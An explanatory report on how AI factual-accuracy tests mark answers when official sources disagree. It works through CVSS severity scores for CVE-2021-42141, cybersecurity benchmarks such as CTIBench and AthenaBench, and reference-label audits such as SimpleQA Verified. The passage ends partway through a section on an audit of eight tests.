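# Measuring AI Factual Error When the Official Reference Disagrees With Itself

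## How vulnerabilities are scored and how AI answers are marked

Evaluators usually measure an AI model's factual accuracy by asking it questions and comparing its answers with reference answers, which they already treat as correct. A reference answer is also called a gold label or ground truth. The method works well when nobody disputes the facts, such as the year a treaty came into force. The results are harder to interpret when competent authorities publish different answers to the same question, publish them late or revise them, because a model can then differ from the reference answer without being wrong.

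Public databases of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, are a good place to study this difficulty. Official bodies catalogue tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year and rate their severity with a published formula. They also publish the judgements that go into the formula, so when two official scores differ, anyone can see which judgements differ.

### From a flaw to a public record

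The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly known vulnerability a unique identifier, such as CVE-2021-42141, and a public entry called a CVE record. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of this work. They are organisations that the programme authorises to issue identifiers and publish records. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products. Others are open-source projects, security researchers, national response teams, or "bug bounty" platforms, through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports 458 CNAs across 40 countries in mid-2025.

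The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out who acts and when. The CNA whose scope best fits the flaw, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines, or does not reply within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and directs another CNA to take over. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE, a US non-profit, acts as the CNA of last resort and accepts requests from the supplier or the person who found the flaw. Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

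A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw if the CNA can determine it, describe the flaw in prose and cite at least one public reference. The CNA may add a severity score but doesn't have to. The rules provide for disagreement over what published records contain and let any party dispute a record. CNAs should correct material errors, but when deciding whether to update a record they should also consider the cost, the record's age and the value of the new information, so an old record of a minor flaw may stay unchanged for a long time.

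The next contributor is the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the NVD, new records typically appear there within an hour. Its staff then "enrich" them with severity scores, weakness types and standardised lists of affected products. They work from the description, the references and other information public at the time, and do not test vulnerabilities themselves. The NVD warns that its assessments may change as more information comes in. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, but since April 2026 it no longer routinely adds its own score where the CNA has supplied one (NIST, 2026).

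CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is also a CNA. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the only designated "authorized data publisher", which means it may add its own block of data to records that others issued. For selected records, CISA fills in missing scores and weakness types and notes whether attackers are known to be using the flaw. One vulnerability can therefore have up to three official scores, from the CNA, the NVD and CISA, and Zhang and colleagues find that these scores often differ.

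Security teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, so they use severity scores to help decide which to fix first. US executive orders and the payment-card industry's security rules rely on NVD data, as do many research papers on prioritizing fixes. Researchers use the same databases as an answer key when they test AI models.

### The eight judgements and the formula

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US-based non-profit association of incident response teams, owns and maintains it. In version 3.1, an analyst judges the flaw on eight base metrics, which describe it in general. CVSS has further metrics for changes over time and for the circumstances of a particular user, but organisations typically publish only the base ones. Seven of the eight base metrics carry a numerical weight.

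| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How near the attacker must be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
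| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something for the attack to work | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed; no weight, but it selects the equation |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
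| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Analysts write the eight values as a string, the vector, in which AV:N stands for "Attack Vector: Network" and so on. The formula combines the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score (ISS), turns that into an Impact figure, and adds a figure for how easy the attack is:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
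- Impact, Scope Unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, Scope Changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score, Scope Unchanged = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
- Base score, Scope Changed = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))

If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Roundup rounds up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. The result falls into one of five severity levels: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

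The constants in the CVSS formula reflect expert judgement rather than a theory of harm. The CVSS working group first sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula's parameters so that the scores would agree with that sorting. A score also holds less information than the vector it is calculated from, since 2,592 possible vectors share at most 101 possible scores.

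A fixed formula turns the vector into a score, so anyone who agrees on the vector must agree on the score. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), a study of how language models score reports of software flaws, uses this to separate errors in calculation from errors in the vector. It puts a model's own vector into the formula and compares the result with the score the model gave. If the two differ, the model has miscalculated, whether or not its vector is right. For one vector whose correct score is 10.0, DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, both from before 2026, answered 9.8.

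Choosing the inputs to a score takes judgment. FIRST's specification defines the base score by the "reasonable worst case" across different installations, and it limits analysts to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. Two careful analysts may set that limit differently, especially when the public description of a flaw is short.

### One flaw, two official scores

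CVE-2021-42141 is a flaw in tinyDTLS, a small open-source library that encrypts traffic between low-powered devices. Two devices begin with a handshake, in which they agree on how to encrypt what follows. According to the two-sentence description in the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-42141* (2024), a faulty handshake could complete even though its messages carried inconsistent "epoch" numbers, and this "may cause denial of service". MITRE reserved the identifier in October 2021 and published the record in January 2024, with no severity score and "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product and version.

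The NVD lists two official vectors for the flaw. They agree on the first five metrics and on Availability. In both, an attacker can exploit the flaw easily over the network, without an account or anyone's help. The harm stays within the same security authority, and service can fail completely. Confidentiality and Integrity are both None in CISA's vector, which also appears in the CVE record, but both High in the other.

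Exploitability is the same for both vectors:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

For the vector that rates all three kinds of harm High, the harm figures are:

- ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.873
- Base score = Roundup(5.873 + 3.887) = Roundup(9.760) = 9.8, Critical

For CISA's vector, which is the same except that C:N and I:N replace C:H and I:H, they are:

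- ISS = 1 − 1 × 1 × 0.44 = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Base score = Roundup(3.595 + 3.887) = Roundup(7.482) = 7.5, High

The whole 2.3-point gap comes from two of the eight judgements, and one of them alone would have changed the severity level. With Confidentiality at High and Integrity still at None, the score is already 9.1, which is Critical. The second change adds only 0.7, because the formula multiplies the three kinds of harm together and each further one counts for less.

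### How a factuality test marks an answer

A factuality test needs a list of questions, a reference answer to each, and a grader. People can do the grading, but for thousands of free-form answers evaluators generally use an automatic grader, often a second language model. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. It marks the model's answer "correct" if it agrees with the reference answer, "incorrect" if it conflicts with it, and "not attempted" if the model abstains, either by declining to answer or by giving a reply such as "I don't know".

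Evaluators then add up the marks, and the score depends on whether they count unattempted questions. A model with 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect and 20 not attempted has an accuracy of 60% over all questions and 75% over those it attempted. A model can raise the first figure by guessing when it is unsure, and the second by declining to answer.

Suppose the question is "What is the CVSS v3.1 base score of CVE-2021-42141?" and the model answers "7.5". The grader marks this correct if the evaluator took the reference answer from CISA, and incorrect if the evaluator used the 9.8 score instead. A reply saying that the NVD lists both 9.8 and 7.5 might get either mark, depending on the grader's instructions. The grader has only the reference answer to check against, so its mark measures agreement with that answer, and how well it also measures truth depends on how accurate the reference is.

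Matching scores can also hide an error. The three kinds of harm have equal weights, so a model that wrongly described this flaw as only leaking secrets would also arrive at 7.5. A grader would have to compare vectors rather than scores to catch the mistake.

Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Description to Score*, ran a large test of the stricter kind. They gave six language models the prose descriptions of more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and asked for each of the eight metrics, but not the total score. They used the vectors in the CVE List, the programme's collection of records, as ground truth, while conceding that scores may vary. GPT-5 did best, matching the list on 79% of metrics, against 57% for a baseline that always picks the most common value. The make-up of the remaining 21% is unclear. Some of it is surely bad judgement by the model, but a defensible choice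 that differed from the CNA's would also be marked wrong.

The researchers also found that accuracy rose sharply when they added the CVE identifier to the prompt, because the models could recall the published vector instead of working one out, so they left identifiers out of the main experiment. The rise in accuracy illustrates the difference between asking what score CISA published for a flaw, which has one right answer on any given date, and asking how severe the flaw is, which calls for a judgement on which official sources may differ. Marking answers to the second question as if they were answers to the first will count some sound judgements as errors.

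### Four causes of a mismatch

A mismatch is any difference between the model's answer and the reference answer, whatever the cause. Besides ordinary model errors in reading or arithmetic, four causes need to be distinguished, and CVE-2021-42141 can illustrate each.

Suppose the model answers that MITRE scored the flaw at 8.6. MITRE published no score, so the model has made one up. This is fabrication, which means asserting a specific claim, such as an identifier, a source or a quoted score, without any basis. Feng and colleagues found a small case behind one of the wrong totals of 9.8, where LLaMA-3.1-405B had invented a numerical weight for Scope, a metric that has none. A grader that compares only the numbers can miss fabrication. If the model in the first example had said that MITRE scored the flaw at 9.8, such a grader with a reference score of 9.8 would have marked the answer correct.

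Now suppose the reference answer is 9.8, but the model answers 7.5 and explains that the description mentions only denial of service. CISA's vector supports the model's answer. The higher score may also be defensible, since an analyst could reason that a library which accepts a malformed security handshake puts the secrecy and integrity of the traffic at risk, even if the description does not mention it. If both positions hold up, the mismatch is a legitimate disagreement, meaning that competent sources differ and each can defend its answer from its own information or assumptions. A contested item is a question on which official or expert sources give different answers.

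The 9.8, however, may not be justified in this way. If the flaw can only interrupt a connection, then High was already the wrong value for Confidentiality and Integrity when the analyst entered it, and the reference answer contains a label error. The two scores look the same in either case, so only evidence about the flaw itself, or about how the analyst reached the vector, can settle whether the 9.8 is a label error.

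A model's answer can also differ from the reference because the record has changed. CISA last updated its data for this flaw on 20 June 2025, seventeen months after the record appeared. If that update added the 7.5 score, an evaluator using an earlier snapshot (a copy of the database from a stated date) would have found no score in the CVE record and might have written "none" as the reference answer. A model that later answered 7.5 would be marked wrong because the reference, though correct when written, was out of date.

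Factual error, hallucination and dishonesty are looser terms that also need to be distinguished. A factual error is a false statement, whatever its cause. Hallucination usually means that a model presents as fact a claim it has no support for, even if the claim happens to be true. Dishonesty means that a model asserts something it does not hold to be true, or claims more confidence than it has. Marking an answer to a contested item incorrect does not by itself establish any of the three.

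Evaluators can handle contested items in four main ways. They can name one official source and one date in advance, and mark every answer right or wrong against that source. They can have experts find and correct faulty reference answers before any model is marked. They can accept every answer that a competent source defends, and give full or partial credit. Or they can assess the support for an answer as well as the answer itself, checking whether the model's sources exist and whether its sources and reasoning support what it claims.

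## The case for marking against one official source

Naming one official source and one date in advance is the simplest way to deal with contested items. Official bodies may still disagree about a flaw, but the evaluator has already decided whose score counts. This works even if the source is wrong about some flaws, as long as its answers are public and fixed.

### Why evaluators fix the reference in advance

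Anyone can repeat such a test and get the same marks. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) is a set of cybersecurity tests for language models with fixed reference answers, which other researchers have reused since. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows how each of five models did on each of 5,483 questions, so readers can check any mark. Repeated runs also agree closely. At the network company Cisco, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran each model on the severity questions ten times for their *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had a mean accuracy of 0.815 with a standard deviation of 0.002.

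A shared reference also lets readers compare results across papers and years. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports results for a later Cisco model and OpenAI's GPT-5 family on the same severity questions, and *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026), a study of how to choose training data, still uses CTIBench's scoring method. Comparison becomes unreliable when research groups choose their own methods. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and concluded that labels, data splits and definitions of success vary too much for readers to treat figures from two papers as the same measurement. A shared reference removes only some of that variation. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found that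 one technical choice in running a test can move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

The official score also matters in practice because some government and industry rules rely on NVD data. A company that must rank its repairs by the NVD's score needs a model that predicts that score. If the model produced a different score, even a better one, the company's ranking would differ from the one its auditors expect.

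Perhaps the strongest argument is that fixing the reference in advance stops evaluators from choosing whichever one makes a model or method look best. In a case from Feng and colleagues, someone reported to Huntr, a bug bounty platform, that a program let users change an account's e-mail address without entering a password. Huntr published a severity score of 8.1 (High), and the NVD published 3.5 (Low). Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, gave the flaw 6.1 when it read the original report and 4.2 when it read a restructured version that separated the reporter's claims from the effects the reporter had demonstrated. Restructuring the report cut the model's error from 2.6 points to 0.7 against the NVD score, but raised it from 2.0 to 3.9 against Huntr's. A researcher who chose the reference after seeing these numbers could report either a large improvement or a large setback.

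The date the data was copied also matters, because databases change. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2025) followed good practice in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, which covers the related task of rating how serious a security incident is. They copied their data on 18 August 2025 and released that copy with the scripts that prepared it.

### How CTIBench and AthenaBench test severity scoring

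CTIBench's severity test uses 1,000 vulnerability descriptions from 2024, taken from the NVD with their CVSS v3 vectors. The prompt asks the model to act as a cybersecurity expert, read one description and return a vector. A standard software library then computes the score from the model's vector, so the model cannot lose marks for bad arithmetic. The evaluators compare this score with the reference score and average the gaps over all N descriptions. The result is the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

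MAD = (1/N) × Σ |model's score − reference score|

Suppose the reference scores for three flaws are 9.8, 9.8 and 6.1, and the model's vectors give 7.5, 9.8 and 5.0. The gaps are 2.3, 0 and 1.1, so the MAD is 3.4 / 3 = 1.13. A lower MAD is better. The MAD doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a model that scores every flaw a point too high gets the same result as one that scores every flaw a point too low. It also doesn't account for severity levels, so a half-point gap counts the same whether or not it changes a High to a Critical.

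In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 did best with a MAD of 1.09, followed by GPT-4 at 1.31, GPT-3.5 at 1.57 and two Llama 3 models at 1.83 and 1.91. All five scored flaws too high more often than too low. Alam and colleagues concede that a short description is not enough for an accurate score, which also requires material such as the original bug report, an analysis of how attackers exploit the flaw, or the software's documentation. The models did worst on Privileges Required, Scope, Confidentiality and Integrity, which the researchers take as a sign that descriptions often leave out the facts needed to judge them.

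Some of the same researchers later built a successor with newer records, which Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) describe in *AthenaBench*. Its severity test has 2,000 flaws published between January and July 2025. The team dropped duplicates and descriptions of fewer than 30 words, and took the NVD's vector wherever both the NVD and a CNA had supplied one. They gave models no web search on this task, since a search could turn up the NVD's own entry. The reference scores ran from 2.3 to 10, a span of 7.7 points, and the researchers used that span to turn the MAD into a percentage:

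Accuracy = 1 − MAD / 7.7

The table gives results for seven of the twelve models. Reversing the formula recovers the MAD.

| Model | Accuracy | MAD in CVSS points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6% | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 74.0% | 2.00 |
| Llama 3-70B | 63.8% | 2.79 |

GPT-5's accuracy of 85.4% means that its scores missed the reference by 1.12 points on average, not that 85.4% of them were right. A program can also get a high percentage without assessing the flaws at all. If the reference scores were spread evenly between 2.3 and 10, a program that gave every flaw 6.15 would miss by 1.925 points on average and get 75%, a higher accuracy than four of the twelve models had.

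On severity, GPT-5 scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4, or about 0.05 of a CVSS point. On another AthenaBench task, naming the technique behind a described attack, accuracy rose from 35.8% for GPT-4 to 76.0% for GPT-5. Either GPT-4 was already close to the best anyone can do on severity from these descriptions, or much of the remaining disagreement comes from the reference scores, or both models make the same kind of error, which greater capability did not fix. The benchmark alone is not enough to tell which. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

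### Marking the eight judgements separately

A single score can hide which judgement went wrong. Jafarikhah and colleagues avoided this by marking each metric separately. Their records date from 2019 onward. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3-70B, all from 2024 or 2025. Each prompt included two worked examples, because two had worked best in a trial on 6,000 records. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always choosing the most common value.

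| Metric | Baseline | GPT-5 | Gain over baseline (points) | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% | 0.81 | 77.74% to 81.92% |
| Attack Vector | 72.65% | 87.96% | 15.31 | 79.01% to 89.42% |
| Privileges Required | 49.51% | 71.61% | 22.10 | 58.49% to 69.74% |
| User Interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% | 25.69 | 75.18% to 87.85% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% | 8.84 | 69.48% to 76.06% |
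| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% | 30.69 | 56.47% to 74.01% |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% | 40.80 | 55.65% to 75.38% |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% | 28.30 | 51.13% to 66.06% |

Attack Complexity is among GPT-5's best metrics by raw accuracy but its worst by improvement over the baseline. GPT-5 barely beat a program that answers "Low" every time, and the other five models did worse than that program. On Privileges Required, GPT-5's accuracy was lower, at 71.61%, but 22 points above the baseline. The largest gain was on Integrity, where the common values are more evenly balanced.

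The models also tended to miss the same records. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that all six were wrong together in 28.7% of cases on Availability and 17.9% on Attack Complexity. The second figure cannot be a share of all records, since GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.34% of them, so the exact size of the overlap is uncertain. It is still far larger than chance would produce, because if the models had made their Availability errors independently, all six would have been wrong together on about 0.4% of records.

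Combining the models helped little because their errors overlap. A vote can correct one model's mistake, but it will confirm a mistake they all make. The researchers trained further classifiers on all six sets of answers and kept the best one for each metric. Average accuracy on records held back for testing rose from GPT-5's 78.55% to 79.54%. Scope improved most, by about three points.

### Full bug reports in place of short descriptions

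Longer reports ought to help if short descriptions were the main obstacle. Feng and colleagues gave models the full text of 240 reports from Huntr, including the reporter's steps for reproducing the flaw and account of its impact. The reference was the vector that the software supplier and the reporter agreed on when reviewing the report. A model's answer counted as correct if its score fell in the same severity level as the reference score.

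The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-R1, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers tried up to four kinds of prompt on each, with and without a worked example and instructions to reason in steps. GPT-4o and the larger Llama had the best accuracy, 49.58%. Always answering "Medium" would have scored 39.17%. With 240 reports, the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about six points either way. Further training on other reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers call that figure optimistic because they chose its training settings using the same 240 reports.

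The newest of these models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, almost two years ago. Feng and colleagues argue that the models' age matters less than it might, because accuracy in their test did not rise with capability. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4o. But a comparison of models released before February 2025 is weak evidence about later ones, and the researchers accept that newer models may score higher. They expect their explanation of why models make errors to hold true for longer than the accuracy figures.

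The models mostly erred by scoring reports too high. Every combination of model and prompt did this for at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst did it for 91.0%. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. The researchers point out that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, whereas a low score needs evidence that no such route exists, which reports rarely include.

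Some errors were purely arithmetical, such as the 9.8 that DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama gave for a vector worth 10.0. That vector has the most severe value on every metric, including Scope: Changed, and its score works out as follows:

- Impact = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05
- Impact + Exploitability = 6.05 + 3.89 = 9.94
- Base score = Roundup(min(1.08 × 9.94, 10)) = 10.0

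DeepSeek-R1 justified its 9.8 by citing a value from an "official calculator". The same vector with Scope: Unchanged does score 9.8, so the model may have reproduced a real score for a slightly different vector. Such errors are wrong under any reference because they contradict the model's own judgements. CTIBench and AthenaBench exclude them by requiring only the vector. This is sensible for testing judgement, but neither benchmark can detect a model that gives the wrong score for its own vector.

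### Why models miss the same records

Models may get the same items wrong because the descriptions have too little detail, the reference answers are faulty, or the models share a bias. Marking against one source does not distinguish between these causes.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer descriptions help models. In CTIBench, models did better as descriptions grew longer, up to a point, and then did worse on the longest. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and a description's length, its information content or the number of products and organisations it names. These measures are crude, because a long description may still omit the one fact that decides a metric, such as whether the attacker needs an account. Three of the four reports that Feng and colleagues examined with newer models concern software libraries, where the severity depends partly on how other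 programs use the library. When the prompt allowed Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 to mark a metric as undetermined, both did so for Attack Vector and Privileges Required on all three. Requiring one value for those metrics makes the model guess what the reference scorer assumed about the missing information.

The same four reports also give reason to doubt the reference. Huntr and the NVD both scored each report, and their scores differed in three cases: 9.3 against 8.8, 9.4 against 9.8, and 8.1 against 3.5 for the e-mail flaw. In the second case, the NVD assumed that an attacker could reach the vulnerable function over a network, which the report did not state. In the third, Huntr's score was based on the assumption that an attacker could then take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. Three of the reports were drawn at random and the researchers picked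 the fourth. Four are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement, but they show that a model's score can be several points off one published score and close to another.

There is also good evidence that the models share a bias. Feng and colleagues gave the eight models an example from the CVSS specification, in which a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. The specification rates Scope as Unchanged because the same security authority covers both Word and the files it can reach. All eight models answered Changed, apparently treating the extent of the damage as proof that it had crossed a security boundary. A thin description or a faulty label can't explain this result, because the specification supplies both the facts and the answer. A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

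Language models' tendency to score higher than the reference also supports marking against one official source. CTIBench found this tendency against scores from the NVD, and Feng and colleagues found it against scores agreed on Huntr, so one source's scoring practices are unlikely to explain all of it. On the Huntr test, a simpler statistical method trained on word counts from other bug reports put most reports in Medium and never correctly identified a Critical one, so the language models' high scores aren't just a property of the reports or the labels. It is still unknown how much of their total error comes from this bias. Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark records how far independent assessors would disagree about the same report, so when a model is 50% accurate, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is model error and how much is reasonable disagreement.

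### Agreement with a source's habits

Every scorer has habits, such as assuming the worst when a description omits details or ignoring harm that nobody has demonstrated. A model that shares the reference scorer's habits will do better than an equally careful model that doesn't. For the same reason, a model trained on one body's scores can lose accuracy when an evaluator switches to another's. Ullah and colleagues similarly conclude from their review that high accuracy at predicting CVSS vectors mostly shows that models can learn the scoring pattern, and does not show that they judge severity better than a human analyst.

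Defenders of the single source reasonably argue that an imperfect reference can still show which of two models is better, provided its faults affect both models' scores about equally. That may be true of random errors. It isn't true of a consistent fault that only one of the models shares, and an evaluator with only one set of scores can't tell which kind of fault is present.

Marking against one database may not keep scoring habits consistent. The CVE List, which Jafarikhah and colleagues treated as ground truth, mixes scores from many CNAs with some that CISA has added. AthenaBench uses the NVD's score where one exists and otherwise keeps the CNA's vector, so its reference is also a mixture. That mixture will shift over time because NIST no longer routinely rescores what a CNA has scored, and the same rule applied to newer records would give a larger share of CNA scores. A change in a model's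 accuracy between the old and new editions could then come from the change of scorers.

A fixed public reference is also exposed to contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched several public training sets for CTIBench questions. They found 73% to 83% of the severity questions, depending on the matching method, in Primus-Reasoning, a set built from CTIBench tasks. A model trained on that set could reproduce the official scores without judging the flaws, and it would get full marks even where those scores are wrong. AthenaBench's newer records reduce the problem for models trained before 2025, but later models may have seen those records too.

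## The case for correcting the reference first

An evaluator who marks models against one official source treats its mistakes as correct answers. The evaluator can instead audit the reference answers before marking any model, correcting the wrong ones where the right answer is clear and removing questions that have no clear answer.

Some reference answers are indisputably wrong. One question in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, describes an internet packet with a 20-byte header and a 32-byte payload and asks for its total length. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the reference answer is 60. Berriche and colleagues found this error in their audit of cybersecurity tests, and correcting it doesn't require weighing one authority against another. It is harder to decide how many of the answers that look faulty are errors of this kind.

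### Label errors in standard machine-learning tests

Machine-learning researchers faced the problem well before they tested chatbots on facts. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used models to estimate the probability of every possible label for each item, and flagged items where another label looked much more likely than the given one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the two largest sets, and said whether they saw the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five accepted the given label, the researchers counted an error.

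On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Northcutt and colleagues put the average error rate at 3.3% or more, with a range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, they counted 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, but most workers agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of these. The workers saw both labels in 597 photographs and neither in 293, and reached no majority on 598. These 1,488 photographs, about half of the "errors", were closer to contested items than to simple mistakes. The researchers left them out when calculating corrected accuracy because there was no agreed correct answer to mark against.

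Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the 1,428 corrected photographs alone. On those photographs, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at reproducing the systematic mistakes of the people who labelled the data. Their method may also explain part of the result, because they used a model called ResNet-50 to flag the photographs and suggest new labels. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second, and ResNet-18, a close relative, could also be expected to do well on the corrected labels.

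### How SimpleQA became SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, which models answer from memory, and quickly became a standard test. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that it had wrong and ambiguous reference answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, cut the test to 1,000 questions and recorded the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step.

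The score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy over all questions and its accuracy over those it attempted. For N questions, of which the model attempted A and got C right:

F1 = 2 / (N/C + A/C) = 2C / (N + A)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. A model with 60 correct answers, 20 incorrect and 20 not attempted has an F1 of 120/180, or 66.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't score well by answering only the few questions it is sure of. On the finished test, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. But it attempted only 35.5% of the questions, so its F1 was 28.3%, compared with Gemini's 55.6%.

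| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect website owners' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Reconcile sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
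| Reconcile sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all leading models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 |

To correct the reference answers, the researchers started with 1,218 questions. They looked for conflicting sources using several models with web search and the web pages that SimpleQA cites. Among questions with non-numeric answers, they corrected the answers they could and removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. They removed another 44 questions with numeric answers because the sources differed from the reference by more than 5%.

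These two steps raised Gemini's F1 score from 54.0 to 56.5. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its plain accuracy. The gain suggests that Gemini had matched the reference on only about a third of the 145 deleted questions, though this estimate is rough because some of the gain came from corrected answers.

Haas and colleagues then added acceptable ranges to many of the numeric answers. Small counts still had to match exactly, but medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. The old grader had marked a model wrong for saying Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Accepting ranges raised Gemini's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without removing any questions, so about 20 of its answers went from incorrect to correct.

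The cleaned test was easier, so the researchers removed 73 questions that all the leading models had solved, to leave developers room to improve. Gemini's score then fell to 55.6. Almost all of the fall comes from removing those questions. An accuracy of 58.4% on 1,073 questions is about 627 right answers, and subtracting 73 leaves 554 out of 1,000.

Gemini thus finished within half a point of its score on the original test. Repairing the faulty answers had added 4.4 points, but a reader who compared only the first and last rows of the table would miss that gain. The choice of hard questions also affected models unequally. At several steps, the researchers preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o's F1 was 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and some of that drop probably comes from the selection. The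 effect of the repair would have been easier to see if Haas and colleagues had released the corrected test separately from the harder one.

These rules would not suit contested severity scores. The two official scores for CVE-2021-42141 are 9.8 and 7.5, a gap of 23%, so the 5% rule would probably exclude a question about its severity. If the question were kept, a model that reported both scores would get no credit, because the revised grader marks an answer with several candidates and no final choice as "not attempted".

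### An audit of eight cybersecurity tests

Berriche and colleagues checked reference answers in a field where official sources are known to disagree. Their eight tests, which include CTIBench and AthenaBench, contain 48,662 questions in total. Ten models answered them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers flagged a question when at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. This produced 1,140 flags, 795 of them in AthenaBench.

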